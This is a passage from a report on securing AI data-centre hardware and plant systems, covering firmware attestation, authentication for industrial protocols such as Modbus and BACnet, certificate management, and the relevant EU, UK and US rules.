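Federal buyers and companies that follow federal practice can also draw on NIST's SP 800-234, which Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published in final form in May. It adapts NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-risk systems to supercomputers, including those that train AI models, and tailors 60 of those controls. Guo and Tomlinson plan to use it as a basis for AI data-centre guidelines.

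The public draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) shows how the controls apply to high-performance computing systems. Only administrators may enter the management zone, through an approved gateway that ordinary users don't share. Integrity checks (control SI-7) cover system software and firmware, but not programs that users install. Operators should clear each accelerator's memory before assigning it to another user (SC-4). They should also take inventory when machines are idle or over a separate management connection, so that scans don't slow computing jobs (CM-8(3)).

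The draft is weaker on the chain of trust. It leaves the control for device authentication, IA-3, at its standard wording, and its list omits four of NIST's existing controls that a buyer would want:

- CM-14, which blocks software and firmware without a recognised signature.
- IA-3(4), on device attestation.
- SI-7(9), on verifying the boot process.
- SI-7(10), on protecting boot firmware.

Buyers can add these by number, after checking the final list.

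In their draft, Guo and colleagues suggest that scanning one of several identical servers may be enough to find vulnerabilities. That works for a flaw that all the servers share, but each server needs its own attestation because an intruder may have altered only one of them.

### Cost and delay

Published performance measurements mostly cover confidential computing, which uses attestation but also encrypts data while the accelerator works on it. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, a company that sells such services, ran language models on an Nvidia H100 with and without confidential computing. The average slowdown was below 7% for typical requests and close to zero for the largest models. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the processor and the accelerator. The test used one accelerator, so it is weak evidence about training jobs that exchange data among thousands.

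Attestation alone should add much less overhead, because it happens at start-up and occasionally afterwards. If each of the 20 devices in the example server took two seconds, checking them one after another would add 40 seconds to a start-up that often takes several minutes.

Firmware reviews could cause longer delays. S.A.F.E. calls for a review of every production version, but owners cannot wait for one before installing an urgent security fix. OCP expects shared reviews to speed up deployment overall, because operators no longer repeat each other's work and reviewers of an update can focus on the changes. A sensible contract would let owners install an urgent fix first and require the review within a set number of weeks.

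### Where the chain fails

Makers sometimes lose control of their signing keys. In 2023 criminals leaked keys stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, including some that protect the first stage of start-up on Intel processors. Owners of the affected machines could not replace those keys because the matching values were in fuses. In 2024 Binarly, a firmware-security company, reported that manufacturers had shipped hundreds of models with a test key from AMI whose certificate was marked "DO NOT TRUST" and whose private half had leaked online. Buyers should ask where a maker keeps its signing keys, whether test and production keys differ, and how the device would switch to a new key.

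Keys inside devices can also leak. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere used equipment costing under $1,000 to record traffic between a processor and its memory, and recovered keys that Intel server processors use to sign attestation reports. The attack needs physical access, so locked racks and trustworthy technicians still matter.

Signed firmware can contain serious flaws. Servers with the MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, would have passed every check because they ran the firmware their makers had approved. The checking code can also be faulty. In 2025 Binarly disclosed ways to bypass the check that some Supermicro BMCs ran before installing an update. The BMC took the list of areas to verify from the update file, so an attacker could point the BMC to untouched copies of those areas and put malicious code elsewhere.

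Old firmware keeps its valid signature after the maker has fixed a flaw, so an attacker can reinstall it. BlackLotus, malware that researchers analysed in 2023, bypassed secure boot on fully updated Windows computers by installing an old Microsoft start-up program. Microsoft had corrected the flaw more than a year earlier but had not revoked the old version. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in the hardware, often in fuses. But operators then cannot go back if an update makes servers crash. Makers can reduce this problem by raising the number only for security fixes, and operators can reduce it by testing updates on a few servers first.

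Known-good values are often the hardest part to obtain. Only the company that built the final firmware can reliably state its digests, and for a BMC with MegaRAC code that is the server brand, not AMI. Some measurements also change legitimately with settings. If a supplier provides no values, the owner can record them from a new server and treat any later difference as suspicious. But if somebody tampered with that server before delivery, the owner will have recorded the tampered version as good. Suppliers should therefore deliver signed values with every release, as they do with SBOMs.

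Finally, staff have to act on the results. One round of checks on 10,000 of the example servers produces 200,000 reports. If 0.1% fail for innocent reasons, such as a missing entry in the list of known-good values, staff will face 200 false alarms and may soon start to ignore alarms or set the verifier to admit servers that fail. Grouping the failures by firmware version makes most of the innocent ones easy to spot. An owner can test the response by installing unapproved firmware on a spare server and measuring how long staff take to investigate.

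## Authenticate and encrypt the commands that run power and cooling

An intruder on a chiller's network can shut it down with an ordinary command, even if the chiller has signed firmware and a complete SBOM. Most protocols that carry commands to power and cooling equipment have no way to check who sent them. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), most OT networks run without authentication or encryption.

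### Protocols that accept any command

Modbus, which the American controller maker Modicon introduced in 1979, is among the simplest of these protocols and still among the most common. A controller uses it to read and write numbered memory locations, called registers, in other devices. Suppose register 16 of Halden Cooling's CC-40, the invented chiller controller, holds the target water temperature in tenths of a degree. Over an ordinary network, the command to set it to 30 °C is 12 bytes long:

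| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `00 01` | Transaction number, which matches the reply to the request |
| `00 00` | Protocol number, always zero for Modbus |
| `00 06` | Six more bytes follow |
| `01` | Unit number of the device |
| `06` | Function: write one register |
| `00 10` | Register 16 |
| `01 2C` | The value 300, meaning 30.0 °C |

The message has no field for a password or a signature, so anyone who can reach the CC-40 can change the temperature. Modbus on a serial line adds a checksum, but it only detects errors caused by electrical noise, and an intruder can compute a correct one. The design made sense when a short cable joined a few devices and an attacker had to be in the room.

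BACnet, the most common protocol in building management systems, dates from 1995 and comes from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. It describes a device as a set of objects, such as a fan or a temperature. In its basic form, anyone on the network can broadcast a request for all devices to identify themselves, and can then read their objects and write new values to them.

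BACnet commands also carry a priority from 1 to 16, and a device uses the command with the lowest priority number. Staff who override a setting by hand normally write at priority 8. An intruder could write at priority 1, which the standard reserves for manual life-safety commands, and the staff's override would then have no effect until somebody cleared the intruder's command.

### Checking the sender and hiding the message

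Protected protocols usually begin like the SPDM exchange between a BMC and an accelerator. The two devices check each other's certificates and agree on a secret key, K. They then attach a short value, a message authentication code (MAC), to each message:

tag = MAC(K, message number ‖ message)

Only a device that has K can compute the right tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards any message whose tag doesn't match. The message number lets the receiver reject a genuine "close the valve" command that an intruder has recorded and sent again.

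OT guidance often calls authentication with a shared key K "signing", although a true digital signature uses a private key that only one device holds. The difference matters when several devices share K, because any of them can then send a valid message in another's name.

In a cooling plant, verifying who sent a message matters more than keeping it secret, and CISA puts authentication and integrity ahead of encryption in operational technology (OT). If owners do encrypt, CISA suggests they prioritise register addresses and function codes, which reveal what the plant is doing, over the constantly changing readings. It also calls for encrypting all traffic that enters or leaves the control network, such as a supplier's remote connection.

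Encryption can hide commands from the owner's own monitoring. The passive sensors that help build an inventory can read plain Modbus and raise an alarm when an unfamiliar computer writes to a register. If the traffic is encrypted, they can see which devices are communicating but not whether a message reads a temperature or changes it. They would also be unable to read commands sent by an intruder with a stolen certificate.

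To secure communication, operators can sign all messages without encrypting any, or encrypt only selected traffic. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that operators whom CISA interviewed often assumed they had to encrypt everything. Encryption usually includes an integrity check, but operators still have to confirm that their devices enforce it.

### What the protected versions do

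Each common protocol now has a protected version, but they differ in what they check and in who has to manage the keys:

| Protocol | What it authenticates | What it encrypts | Who issues the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus/TCP Security | Both devices, then every message | Normally every message | A certificate authority that the owner or a supplier runs |
| BACnet Secure Connect | Each device and the hub, then every message | Every message | The site's certificate authority |
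| OPC UA | Both programs, then every message, and optionally the user | Nothing or every message, as configured | A certificate authority, or each program for itself |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Critical commands, and other messages if configured | Nothing | The utility or site operator, which distributes shared keys |
| IEC 62351 for relay messages | Every message | Optional | A key server on the site |

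Modbus/TCP Security, published by the Modbus Organization in 2018, leaves the 12 bytes unchanged and sends them through TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. A certificate can also give its holder a role, such as operator or viewer, which the receiving device can check before it changes a register. Protected Modbus uses a different network port from the plain version. If the installer leaves the plain port open, an attacker can use it, so the contract should require the supplier to close that port.

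ASHRAE added BACnet Secure Connect to its BACnet standard in 2019. Devices connect through TLS to a central hub, which passes messages between them, and a second hub can take over if the first fails. The hub decrypts each message and encrypts it again, so an attacker who controls the hub can alter commands for the whole building. A certificate admits a device to the network but does not by itself limit what the device may write, so an attacker who controls a lobby thermostat might be able to change a chiller's settings. Messages also lose their protection when a router passes them to an older BACnet segment.

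OPC UA connects control software with equipment from many makers. It has three security modes: none, signing, and signing with encryption. During commissioning, installers sometimes choose "none" or set the software to accept any certificate, then forget to change the setting back. The acceptance test should include a connection attempt with an unknown certificate, which the device should refuse.

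Electricity and water utilities use DNP3 to control substations and remote sites, so a data centre with its own substation may use it too. Under version 5 of DNP3's authentication, a remote device that receives a critical command, such as one to open a breaker, replies with a random challenge. The control centre must return a message authentication code computed over the challenge and the command. Operators can leave ordinary readings unauthenticated, but an attacker could then send the control centre false ones.

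IEC 62351 is a family of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission for securing power-system protocols. It includes rules for using TLS. DNP3's authentication follows the approach in one part, and another specifies how to protect the very fast messages between protective relays.

### A cooling valve polled once a second

Suppose a controller queries a cooling valve once a second over an ordinary network, and the request and reply together take 5 milliseconds (ms). Each device's modest processor needs 0.1 ms to compute or check an authentication tag. The sender computes a tag for each message and the receiver checks it, so authentication adds 0.4 ms across the two messages. The exchange then takes 5.4 ms of the 1,000 available, and the extra bytes add almost no time on a modern network.

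Opening the connection takes much longer because of the public-key calculations. If each valve takes 300 ms and the controller handles them one at a time, reconnecting 50 valves after a network switch restarts would take 15 seconds. Reconnecting 500 would take two and a half minutes, and the densest racks might already be slowing down by then. The valves therefore need a safe position to hold while they wait, and the owner should test restarting the whole plant, not just one device.

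Old serial lines have less spare capacity. At 9,600 bits per second, a 16-byte authentication tag takes about 17 ms to send, or 33 ms for a request and its reply. If 30 valves on one line were polled every second, the tags alone would fill the entire second. The owner would have to poll less often, shorten the tags or replace the line.

These times are assumptions, and actual times depend on the processor and the maker's software. Help Net Security reports that CISA has urged manufacturers to publish bandwidth and performance tests, so buyers cannot assume a data sheet will include these figures. They should ask for measurements from the exact model with protection switched on, including the time to reconnect.

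### A protective relay with three milliseconds

A protective relay measures electric current and orders a breaker to open when it detects a fault. Delay lets the fault do more damage. IEC 61850, the main standard for communication within substations, limits the end-to-end delivery time of certain protection messages to 3 ms. The operators CISA interviewed worried that signing messages would push delivery past this limit on devices with slow processors.

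If the relay, the network and the breaker's controller already use 2 ms, computing and checking a MAC at 0.1 ms each would bring the total to 2.2 ms, which is within the time limit. A digital signature that takes 4 ms to create and 1 ms to check would bring it to 7 ms, which is over the limit. The first edition of the IEC 62351 rules for relay messages specified digital signatures, which proved too slow for ordinary relay hardware. The 2020 edition uses MACs.

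TLS would not work well here even with faster processors, because it secures a connection between two devices and a relay sends the same message to several at once. Under IEC 62351, a key server gives the whole group the same key in advance. This saves time during a fault, but an attacker who extracts the key from one relay can forge messages from any other in the group. The relays also need a rule for what to do if the key server fails. Continuing with the last key is usually safer than ignoring trip messages.

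Encrypting the messages would bring little benefit, since anyone can tell that a breaker has opened, and it would make it harder for engineers to reconstruct a fault from recorded traffic. An external security gateway at each end could also use up the remaining time. If each added 0.5 ms, the total delay would reach the 3 ms limit. Owners should keep such relays on their own network and turn on message authentication codes (MACs) where every device in the group supports them. Many installations avoid the problem by running a wire directly from the relay to the breaker.

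### Why operators rarely use them

Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, according to a CISA statement quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 10 February 2026, CISA published a study of why operators rarely use them, *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*. CISA interviewed owners and operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) notes that CISA also worked with equipment manufacturers and standards bodies. Interviews like these can identify the barriers operators face, but they can't measure how many operators each barrier affects, and none of the five sectors was data centres.

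Cost was a primary barrier. Operators told CISA that upgrading a component for secure communication could cost as much as the component itself, sometimes with a licence fee on top. They also had to pay for training and for a system to manage certificates. Many found segmentation and network monitoring easier to budget for and justify.

*Contractor Implications of CISA’s OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), from GovWin, a market-research service for government contractors, emphasises that some manufacturers charge an extra licence fee to turn on a secure communications server. It also describes an owner who had to remove an entire system after the vendor of its proprietary technology went out of business. An open standard would have made it easier to find another supplier.

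Most operators in the study found certificates difficult and needed outside help to set up or maintain them. Responsibility was often unclear because operations staff managed the field devices, security staff managed the certificates, and nobody was in charge of both.

Operators also feared outages, delay, crowded networks and losing the ability to inspect traffic when something went wrong. These fears are reasonable for old equipment. Richard Groome of e2e-assure, a security-monitoring company, told Industrial News (*CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators*, 2026) that weak hardware, vendor restrictions or safety-certification limits can prevent operators from safely adding encryption to an existing system. His company sells the monitoring he recommends instead, but the constraints he describes are real.

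The owner of a new AI data centre has less excuse for leaving these commands unprotected. Suppose the building has 2,000 plant controllers at $2,000 each. If protection doubled their price, the owner would pay another $4 million, a small sum for a building that may cost billions. The owner can also choose compatible devices from the start and test them before any servers depend on them. The case is weaker for an operator that takes over an existing building, where installation and downtime may cost more than the devices.

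### When a certificate expires

A factory certificate proves that a controller is a genuine CC-40, but every other CC-40 has one too. The plant needs a second certificate to identify the controller as one of its own. The owner has to run a certificate authority, a well-protected system that issues and renews these certificates, or pay somebody to run it. Certificates have to be available at any hour, because a replacement for a failed controller cannot join the network without one. Spare controllers should have theirs before they go into the storeroom.

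Devices normally check a certificate's expiry date when they open a connection, so an open connection may continue for weeks after the certificate expires. The fault then appears only when something restarts, perhaps during a power cut. If the installer issued all the certificates on the same day, the standby pumps will fail to reconnect along with the main ones. If a controller's clock battery has died, its clock may reset to a date before the certificate was valid, and the controller will reject it.

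Operators told CISA they worried that an expired certificate could cause devices to drop critical safety messages. In a data centre, the controller might lose contact with its valves and pumps. Whether cooling then stops depends on what each device does without commands, so the contract should specify a safe fallback, such as keeping the pump at its last speed.

According to CISA's zero-trust guide, digital signatures are generally safer than full encryption when a certificate expires, because messages remain readable and operations can continue. This holds only if the receiver accepts messages that fail the signature check. A receiver that accepts all of them would also accept a false command, and the signature would then only help staff detect the attack.

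A better rule treats expired certificates and invalid signatures differently. If the signature is valid but the certificate has expired, the sender still has the right private key, so a device on the plant network can accept the message and raise a prominent alarm. The device should reject any message with an invalid signature. Because expiry would no longer block the certificates of stolen or retired devices, this rule needs another dependable way to block them. Buyers should ask whether the equipment can tell the two cases apart, because some software treats them as the same error.

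Owners can also prevent most expiries. The certificate system should renew each certificate automatically well before it expires, and give main and standby equipment different expiry dates. The certificate authority's own certificate needs a renewal reminder too, because its expiry could invalidate all the others at once. Owners can easily test the effect of an expiry by deliberately letting a standby pump's certificate expire.

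### The 2026 zero-trust guidance

Zero trust is an approach in which systems check every user, device and connection, even those already on the network, on the assumption that an intruder may be inside. It works poorly with protocols like Modbus, which carry no credentials to check. US agencies issued two documents in 2026 on how to adapt it to OT.

CISA published its guide on 29 April with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. It says that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to OT is neither reasonable nor feasible. Several of its recommendations affect how a data centre would set up its plant:

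- Owners should keep the accounts and login system for OT separate from those for the office, so that a stolen office password does not open the plant.
- Staff need an emergency way in when the access controls fail, with a written procedure and close auditing.
- Remote users should enter through a single, hardened computer called a jump host, using more than a password.
- Suppliers should get access only for the hours they need, and the owner should record what they do.

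The National Security Agency (NSA) followed on 8 October with a cybersecurity information sheet, *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. It is mainly for military and defence networks, but the NSA says it also applies to people protecting other critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reports. The announcement sets no deadline. According to ExecutiveGov, the sheet warns that attackers are using AI to automate reconnaissance and develop attacks faster. Private data-centre owners can draw contract terms from both documents, but neither is binding on them.

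CISA's study of barriers suggests a gradual start. As GovWin describes it, operators first sign messages without encrypting them, and don't drop messages that fail the signature check. They then fix the failures and tighten the rules as their confidence grows. Remote access, traffic between networks, firmware uploads and changes to control programs take priority.

The first stage does not stop an attack, so it needs an end date. A sensible period would include a full generator test and a switch between main and standby cooling, because these rare events produce messages that a normal week does not. The owner should then block messages that fail authentication, one group of devices at a time, starting with a group that has a standby.

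### Equipment that cannot authenticate

Many controllers will never support a protected protocol, and CISA notes that OT equipment can stay in service for decades. Owners can add other protections around such equipment or replace it.

**Segmentation** divides the network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. CISA calls it one of the most effective controls in OT and often the main line of defence. A firewall that can inspect Modbus commands can let the monitoring system read registers but allow only the plant controller to write to them. Each cooling plant should have its own zone, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the standby equipment in another, and should keep running if it loses contact with the others.

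Segmentation fails when somebody misconfigures a switch, leaves a rule too broad or plugs in a modem. It also doesn't protect devices from others in the same zone, so an intruder there can send them false Modbus commands. According to GovWin, CISA doubts in its study that segmentation is enough by itself, because Chinese state-sponsored attackers have repeatedly reached field networks that were supposed to be separate.

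A pair of **gateways**, one beside the controller and one beside the old device, can carry plain messages over a connection protected by TLS. The cable between the old device and its gateway remains open to anyone who can reach it, so that gateway belongs in the same locked cabinet as the device. Gateways can also fail or contain flaws, so the owner needs a spare, a way to run the device locally, and an SBOM for the gateway.

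A gateway should start in monitoring-only mode, recording what it would have blocked. Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells identity software, gave this advice at an event covered in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*. At the same event, Walid Dimachkie of Appgate, which sells access controls, recommended treating contractors' computers as already compromised and routing their sessions through an intermediary that can cut them off.

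**One-way links**, or data diodes, are devices whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A typical one has a light transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other. They work well for sending temperatures and alarms to the office network or a supplier's cloud service, because even an attacker who controls the receiving computer cannot send anything back through the link. This also means they cannot carry commands or remote repairs to the plant. Most network protocols expect a reply, so the owner needs extra software on each side to imitate one.

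Only replacement removes the weakness from the device itself. CISA favours replacing devices gradually through normal purchasing. The inventory ranks devices by what an attacker could do with them, so a remote-access gateway or a building-wide controller should be replaced before an isolated pump. New equipment should arrive with the protected protocol turned on and no separate licence to buy. CISA notes that makers and installers often leave these features off to simplify integration.

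Equipment bought now may also outlast its cryptography, because large quantum computers could break the public-key methods in current certificates. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) explains that secure communication often depends on public keys even when shared keys protect most of the data. The replacement methods produce much larger signatures. A signature from ML-DSA, a common replacement, is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical signature today, and would take about two and a half seconds to send on the 9,600-bit-per-second serial line. Buyers should ask whether a software update can change the algorithms and whether the processor and network could handle the new ones. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists post-quantum questions for vendors, dated 4 November 2026.

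### Authentic commands that cause harm

An engineer's workstation needs permission to reprogram a controller, so an attacker who takes it over can send commands with valid signatures through a working firewall. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article, argues that owners should therefore test what happens when an attacker controls an authorised route, and when the operator's display shows false readings. It also says suppliers should provide evidence of limits on what each connection can write.

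The device itself should enforce some of those limits. The CC-40 could reject any request for water above 32 °C, whoever sends it, and require a person to turn a key on its cabinet before it accepts a new control program. A thermometer independent of the controller would show staff when the display is wrong.

Monitoring can find some of the rest because plant traffic is regular. CISA suggests either defining the valid range of behaviour and raising an alarm outside it, or learning what is normal and looking for deviations. The learning period has to cover every way of running the plant, including generator tests, or normal operations will set off alarms. Where messages have no authentication, CISA also recommends watching their timing. If a controller polls a valve once a second and the valve starts receiving two requests a second, someone else may be sending the extra requests.

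## Find out what laws and standards already require

Owners can insist on a few of these protections by law and on the rest only by contract. Most of the laws bind equipment makers, electricity companies or government agencies, not the owner of a private data centre. The position in early December 2026 was:

| Rule | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Companies that make, import or distribute connected products | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
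| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium and large data-centre and cloud providers | In force through national laws |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Most data centres, and suppliers that a regulator designates | Not yet law |
| US memorandum M-26-05 | Federal agencies | In force since 23 January 2026 |
| FCC Covered List | Companies that make, import or sell the listed equipment | In force |
| NERC CIP standards | Companies that own or run the high-voltage grid | In force, with revisions due |
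| IEC 62443 | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | Voluntary |

### What the EU requires of equipment makers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network, wherever the maker is based. That includes servers, switches, chiller controllers and building management software.

The Act's text requires manufacturers to produce an SBOM but not to give it to customers, though commentators disagree about whether an SBOM is required at all. Annex I requires manufacturers to document the components in a product, including by drawing up a machine-readable SBOM, and Article 13 makes this binding for as long as the manufacturer supports the product. The SBOM goes into the technical documentation, which the manufacturer must show to the national authorities that enforce product rules if they make a reasoned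 request. Annex II, which covers the information customers receive, mentions the SBOM only for manufacturers that decide to share it, so someone who read only that annex could conclude that SBOMs are optional.

The required list is also shorter than the one CISA asks for, since it must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", much like NTIA's 2021 minimum. Halden Cooling could therefore leave SlimTLS off the list for its CC-40. The European Commission may later specify the list's format and contents, but for now buyers who want the full list need a contract term requiring it. According to the Act's introduction, any public or private buyer may set additional requirements for its own purchases.

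Beyond SBOMs, the Act requires products to control access by means such as authentication, protect commands and settings from unauthorised changes, and go on sale in a secure default configuration without known exploitable flaws. A controller that obeys any Modbus command would seem to fail the rule on commands. But these requirements apply only "where applicable", based on the maker's own risk assessment. A maker could argue that a requirement does not apply because its controller is meant for an isolated network, as long as it records this justification in the technical documentation. Buyers have no automatic right to see the justification, so they should ask for it.

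Makers assess most products themselves. The Act lists categories that face stricter assessment, including switches, network interfaces, operating systems and firewalls. It does not name BMCs, building management systems or industrial controllers, although the Commission's 2022 proposal listed industrial controllers.

Makers must also deal with flaws in components they buy from others. If the Act had applied in full in March 2025, each server brand that used MegaRAC would have had to fix the flaw in its own products without delay, even though AMI wrote the code.

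The support period must reflect how long customers can reasonably expect to use the product. It must last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter, and the maker must state the month and year it ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. Chillers and switchgear often run longer than that, so owners should compare the end date for support with the planned life of the plant.

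Equipment that reaches the EU market before 11 December 2027 is exempt from most of these duties unless somebody substantially modifies it later. An owner who fits out a data centre in 2026 or early 2027 will therefore need to get the same protections by contract. After 11 December 2027, makers that break the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

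### Reporting attacks on products

The reporting duties already apply, including to older products. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, which would probably include an attack like the one on SolarWinds.

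These duties begin only when the maker knows of an attack. When AMI disclosed the MegaRAC flaw, nobody had reported an attack that used it, so brands would not yet have had to report the flaw. Owners still need to follow suppliers' advisories and search their SBOMs.

The Act also covers a supplier's cloud service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. A service that lets technicians control a chiller remotely could qualify. General cloud computing comes under the NIS2 Directive instead.

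### What the EU requires of operators

The 2022 NIS2 directive sets security duties for organisations in important sectors, including medium-sized and larger companies that provide data-centre or cloud services. It does not treat a company's in-house data centre as a data-centre service, so an AI developer that trains models in its own data centre may fall outside that category. If the developer also rents out computing power, it probably counts as a cloud provider.

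Operators must manage the risks to their systems, including risks from direct suppliers, and keep an inventory of equipment. A 2024 implementing regulation gives data-centre and cloud providers more detail, for instance on the security terms of supplier contracts. Neither text requires operators to collect SBOMs. Operators must report significant incidents within 24 hours and give fuller details within 72. For large providers, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

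NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. An operator therefore has to check the law of each country where it works. Countries may demand more than the EU minimum. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's introduction, they may require NIS2 organisations to use products with stricter security, and may restrict suppliers for non-technical reasons, which could include a foreign government's influence over the supplier.

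### The UK's unfinished Bill

The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 don't cover data centres as such. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025, would add them (Mondaq, *Data And Cyber School*, 2026). The House of Commons passed the Bill in June 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords (MLex, *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework*, 2026). The government was still proposing amendments in October, and the Bill had not become law by mid-November, so it created no duties at that point.

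According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill would cover data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner. Few AI data centres would fall below these thresholds. The Bill's definition of a data centre includes power supply, cooling and environmental controls, which NIST's draft SP 800-239 leaves out.

Operators would register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. They would have to report an incident within 24 hours and give full details within 72. They would also have to report some attacks that had not yet disrupted anything, such as an intruder preparing for a later attack. Affected customers would have to be notified too. The most serious breaches of these rules could bring a fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

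The details of the security measures will come later in secondary legislation and codes of practice, so it is too early to say whether they will mention SBOMs or device authentication. The Bill also lets regulators designate critical suppliers, and Mondaq suggests these could include companies that provide cooling or power management to data centres. Microsoft has objected that a cloud company could face two sets of duties for the same building.

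Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported in August that the UK government was considering a new power to ban purchases from risky vendors.

The government is also using an incentive to get some of the same results. Under the Data Centre Covenant, published on 28 October, data centres that the government judges "strategic" can get help with grid connections if they pass five tests. One test is security, which includes cyber standards above the baseline. According to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), the definition of "strategic" is still unsettled. A developer facing years of waiting for power may well take the covenant more seriously than a possible fine.

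Singapore will license large data centres directly. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that parliament passed the law on 7 October 2026, and that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence. Most of the major ones will also have to report cyber incidents.

### US rules on federal purchases

No general US law requires private data centres to obtain SBOMs or authenticate their equipment. The main federal effort worked through government purchasing. Executive Order 14028, issued in May 2021 after the SolarWinds attack, called for guidance on secure software development and on giving buyers SBOMs.

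The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies run, turned part of the order into a rule. Memorandum M-22-18, of September 2022, required agencies to use only software whose producers attested to following secure development practices. M-23-16, of June 2023, extended the deadlines and clarified the scope. Producers signed a standard form, and agencies normally accepted it without an independent check. SBOMs stayed optional because each agency could decide under M-22-18 whether it needed one.

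On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew both memoranda. In a new memorandum, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Russell Vought (2026) called the old process unproven and burdensome. He wrote that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", kept agencies from developing requirements that suited them, and neglected insecure hardware.

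Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of software and hardware and develop their own policies for checking both. They may continue using the attestation form, and may write contracts that require a current SBOM on request. For a cloud service, the SBOM should describe the live production system. Vought also refers agencies to CISA's framework for hardware bills of materials and to its 2025 draft of minimum SBOM elements, which CISA has since replaced with the final 2026 version. He did not revoke Executive Order 14028.

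These memoranda bind agencies, so they normally affect an AI data centre only when it sells computing to the government or buys from companies that sell to the government. The operator can still copy the optional terms into its own contracts, and suppliers with federal customers may already have the paperwork.

The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 also applies only to the government's own data centres. It called for minimum requirements on matters such as power failures, physical intrusion and information security. Congress set it to expire on 1 October 2026, so anyone citing it should check whether a later law extended it.

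### US restrictions on foreign suppliers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of communications equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. It includes equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and surveillance cameras from Hikvision and Dahua. New models of listed equipment can't get the authorisation they need to be sold in the US. In October 2025 the FCC extended the ban to new devices that contain listed modules, such as a cellular modem inside a controller. The FCC keeps changing the list, so buyers should check it each time they order.

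The Covered List generally does not require private owners to remove equipment they already have. A stricter rule, section 889 of a 2018 defence law, bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that rely on equipment from Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese makers. A data centre that wants federal customers therefore needs to know which brands are in its switches and cameras.

WilmerHale lists other federal rules that depend more on who is involved than on how secure the equipment is. The government can review foreign investment in data centres and foreign purchases of land near listed military sites. A Justice Department programme restricts arrangements that give people tied to certain countries access to sensitive data, and a supplier's remote access can count as such an arrangement. Export controls cover advanced chips, and WilmerHale advises operators to check who their cloud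 customers are and what they will use the chips for.

None of these rules would catch an ordinary flaw in a permitted supplier's firmware.

### Why the electricity rules usually stop at the meter

The US power industry has some of the oldest compulsory cybersecurity rules for OT. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They apply to the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid, and most of the requirements cover only the control systems with the greatest effect on the grid.

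CIP-013, the supply-chain standard, requires these companies to have a plan for judging the risks when they buy control systems. The plan must cover how suppliers disclose flaws and report incidents, how the company checks that software is genuine and unaltered, and how it controls suppliers' remote access. The standard doesn't require an SBOM. It also doesn't regulate the terms of the final contract, so a utility can comply even if the supplier refuses a term the utility asked for.

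Another standard, CIP-015, will require monitoring of traffic inside control networks, which could reveal an intruder who has already passed the firewall. FERC approved it in June 2025, and its deadlines start in 2028. Since April 2026, CIP-003 has required controls on suppliers' remote access to lower-impact systems.

In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen the supply-chain standards, partly because companies had too much freedom to decide how thoroughly they assess suppliers. NERC has 18 months to propose changes, so utilities have no new version to follow yet.

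The CIP standards normally do not apply to a data centre because it is a customer of the grid. NERC enforces them against companies that it registers for particular functions, such as owning transmission lines or generators. Using 500 MW does not by itself require a company to register. The utility is required to protect its own relays, but not the customer's switchgear, batteries or cooling. A data centre could need to register if it owns a large power plant that feeds the grid, or transmission equipment that serves others.

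The 2026 proposals for large electricity users deal mostly with problems other than cybersecurity. In June, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large users. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) identifies five main issues, none of them about cybersecurity. They include connection studies, the cost of grid upgrades and generators on the same site.

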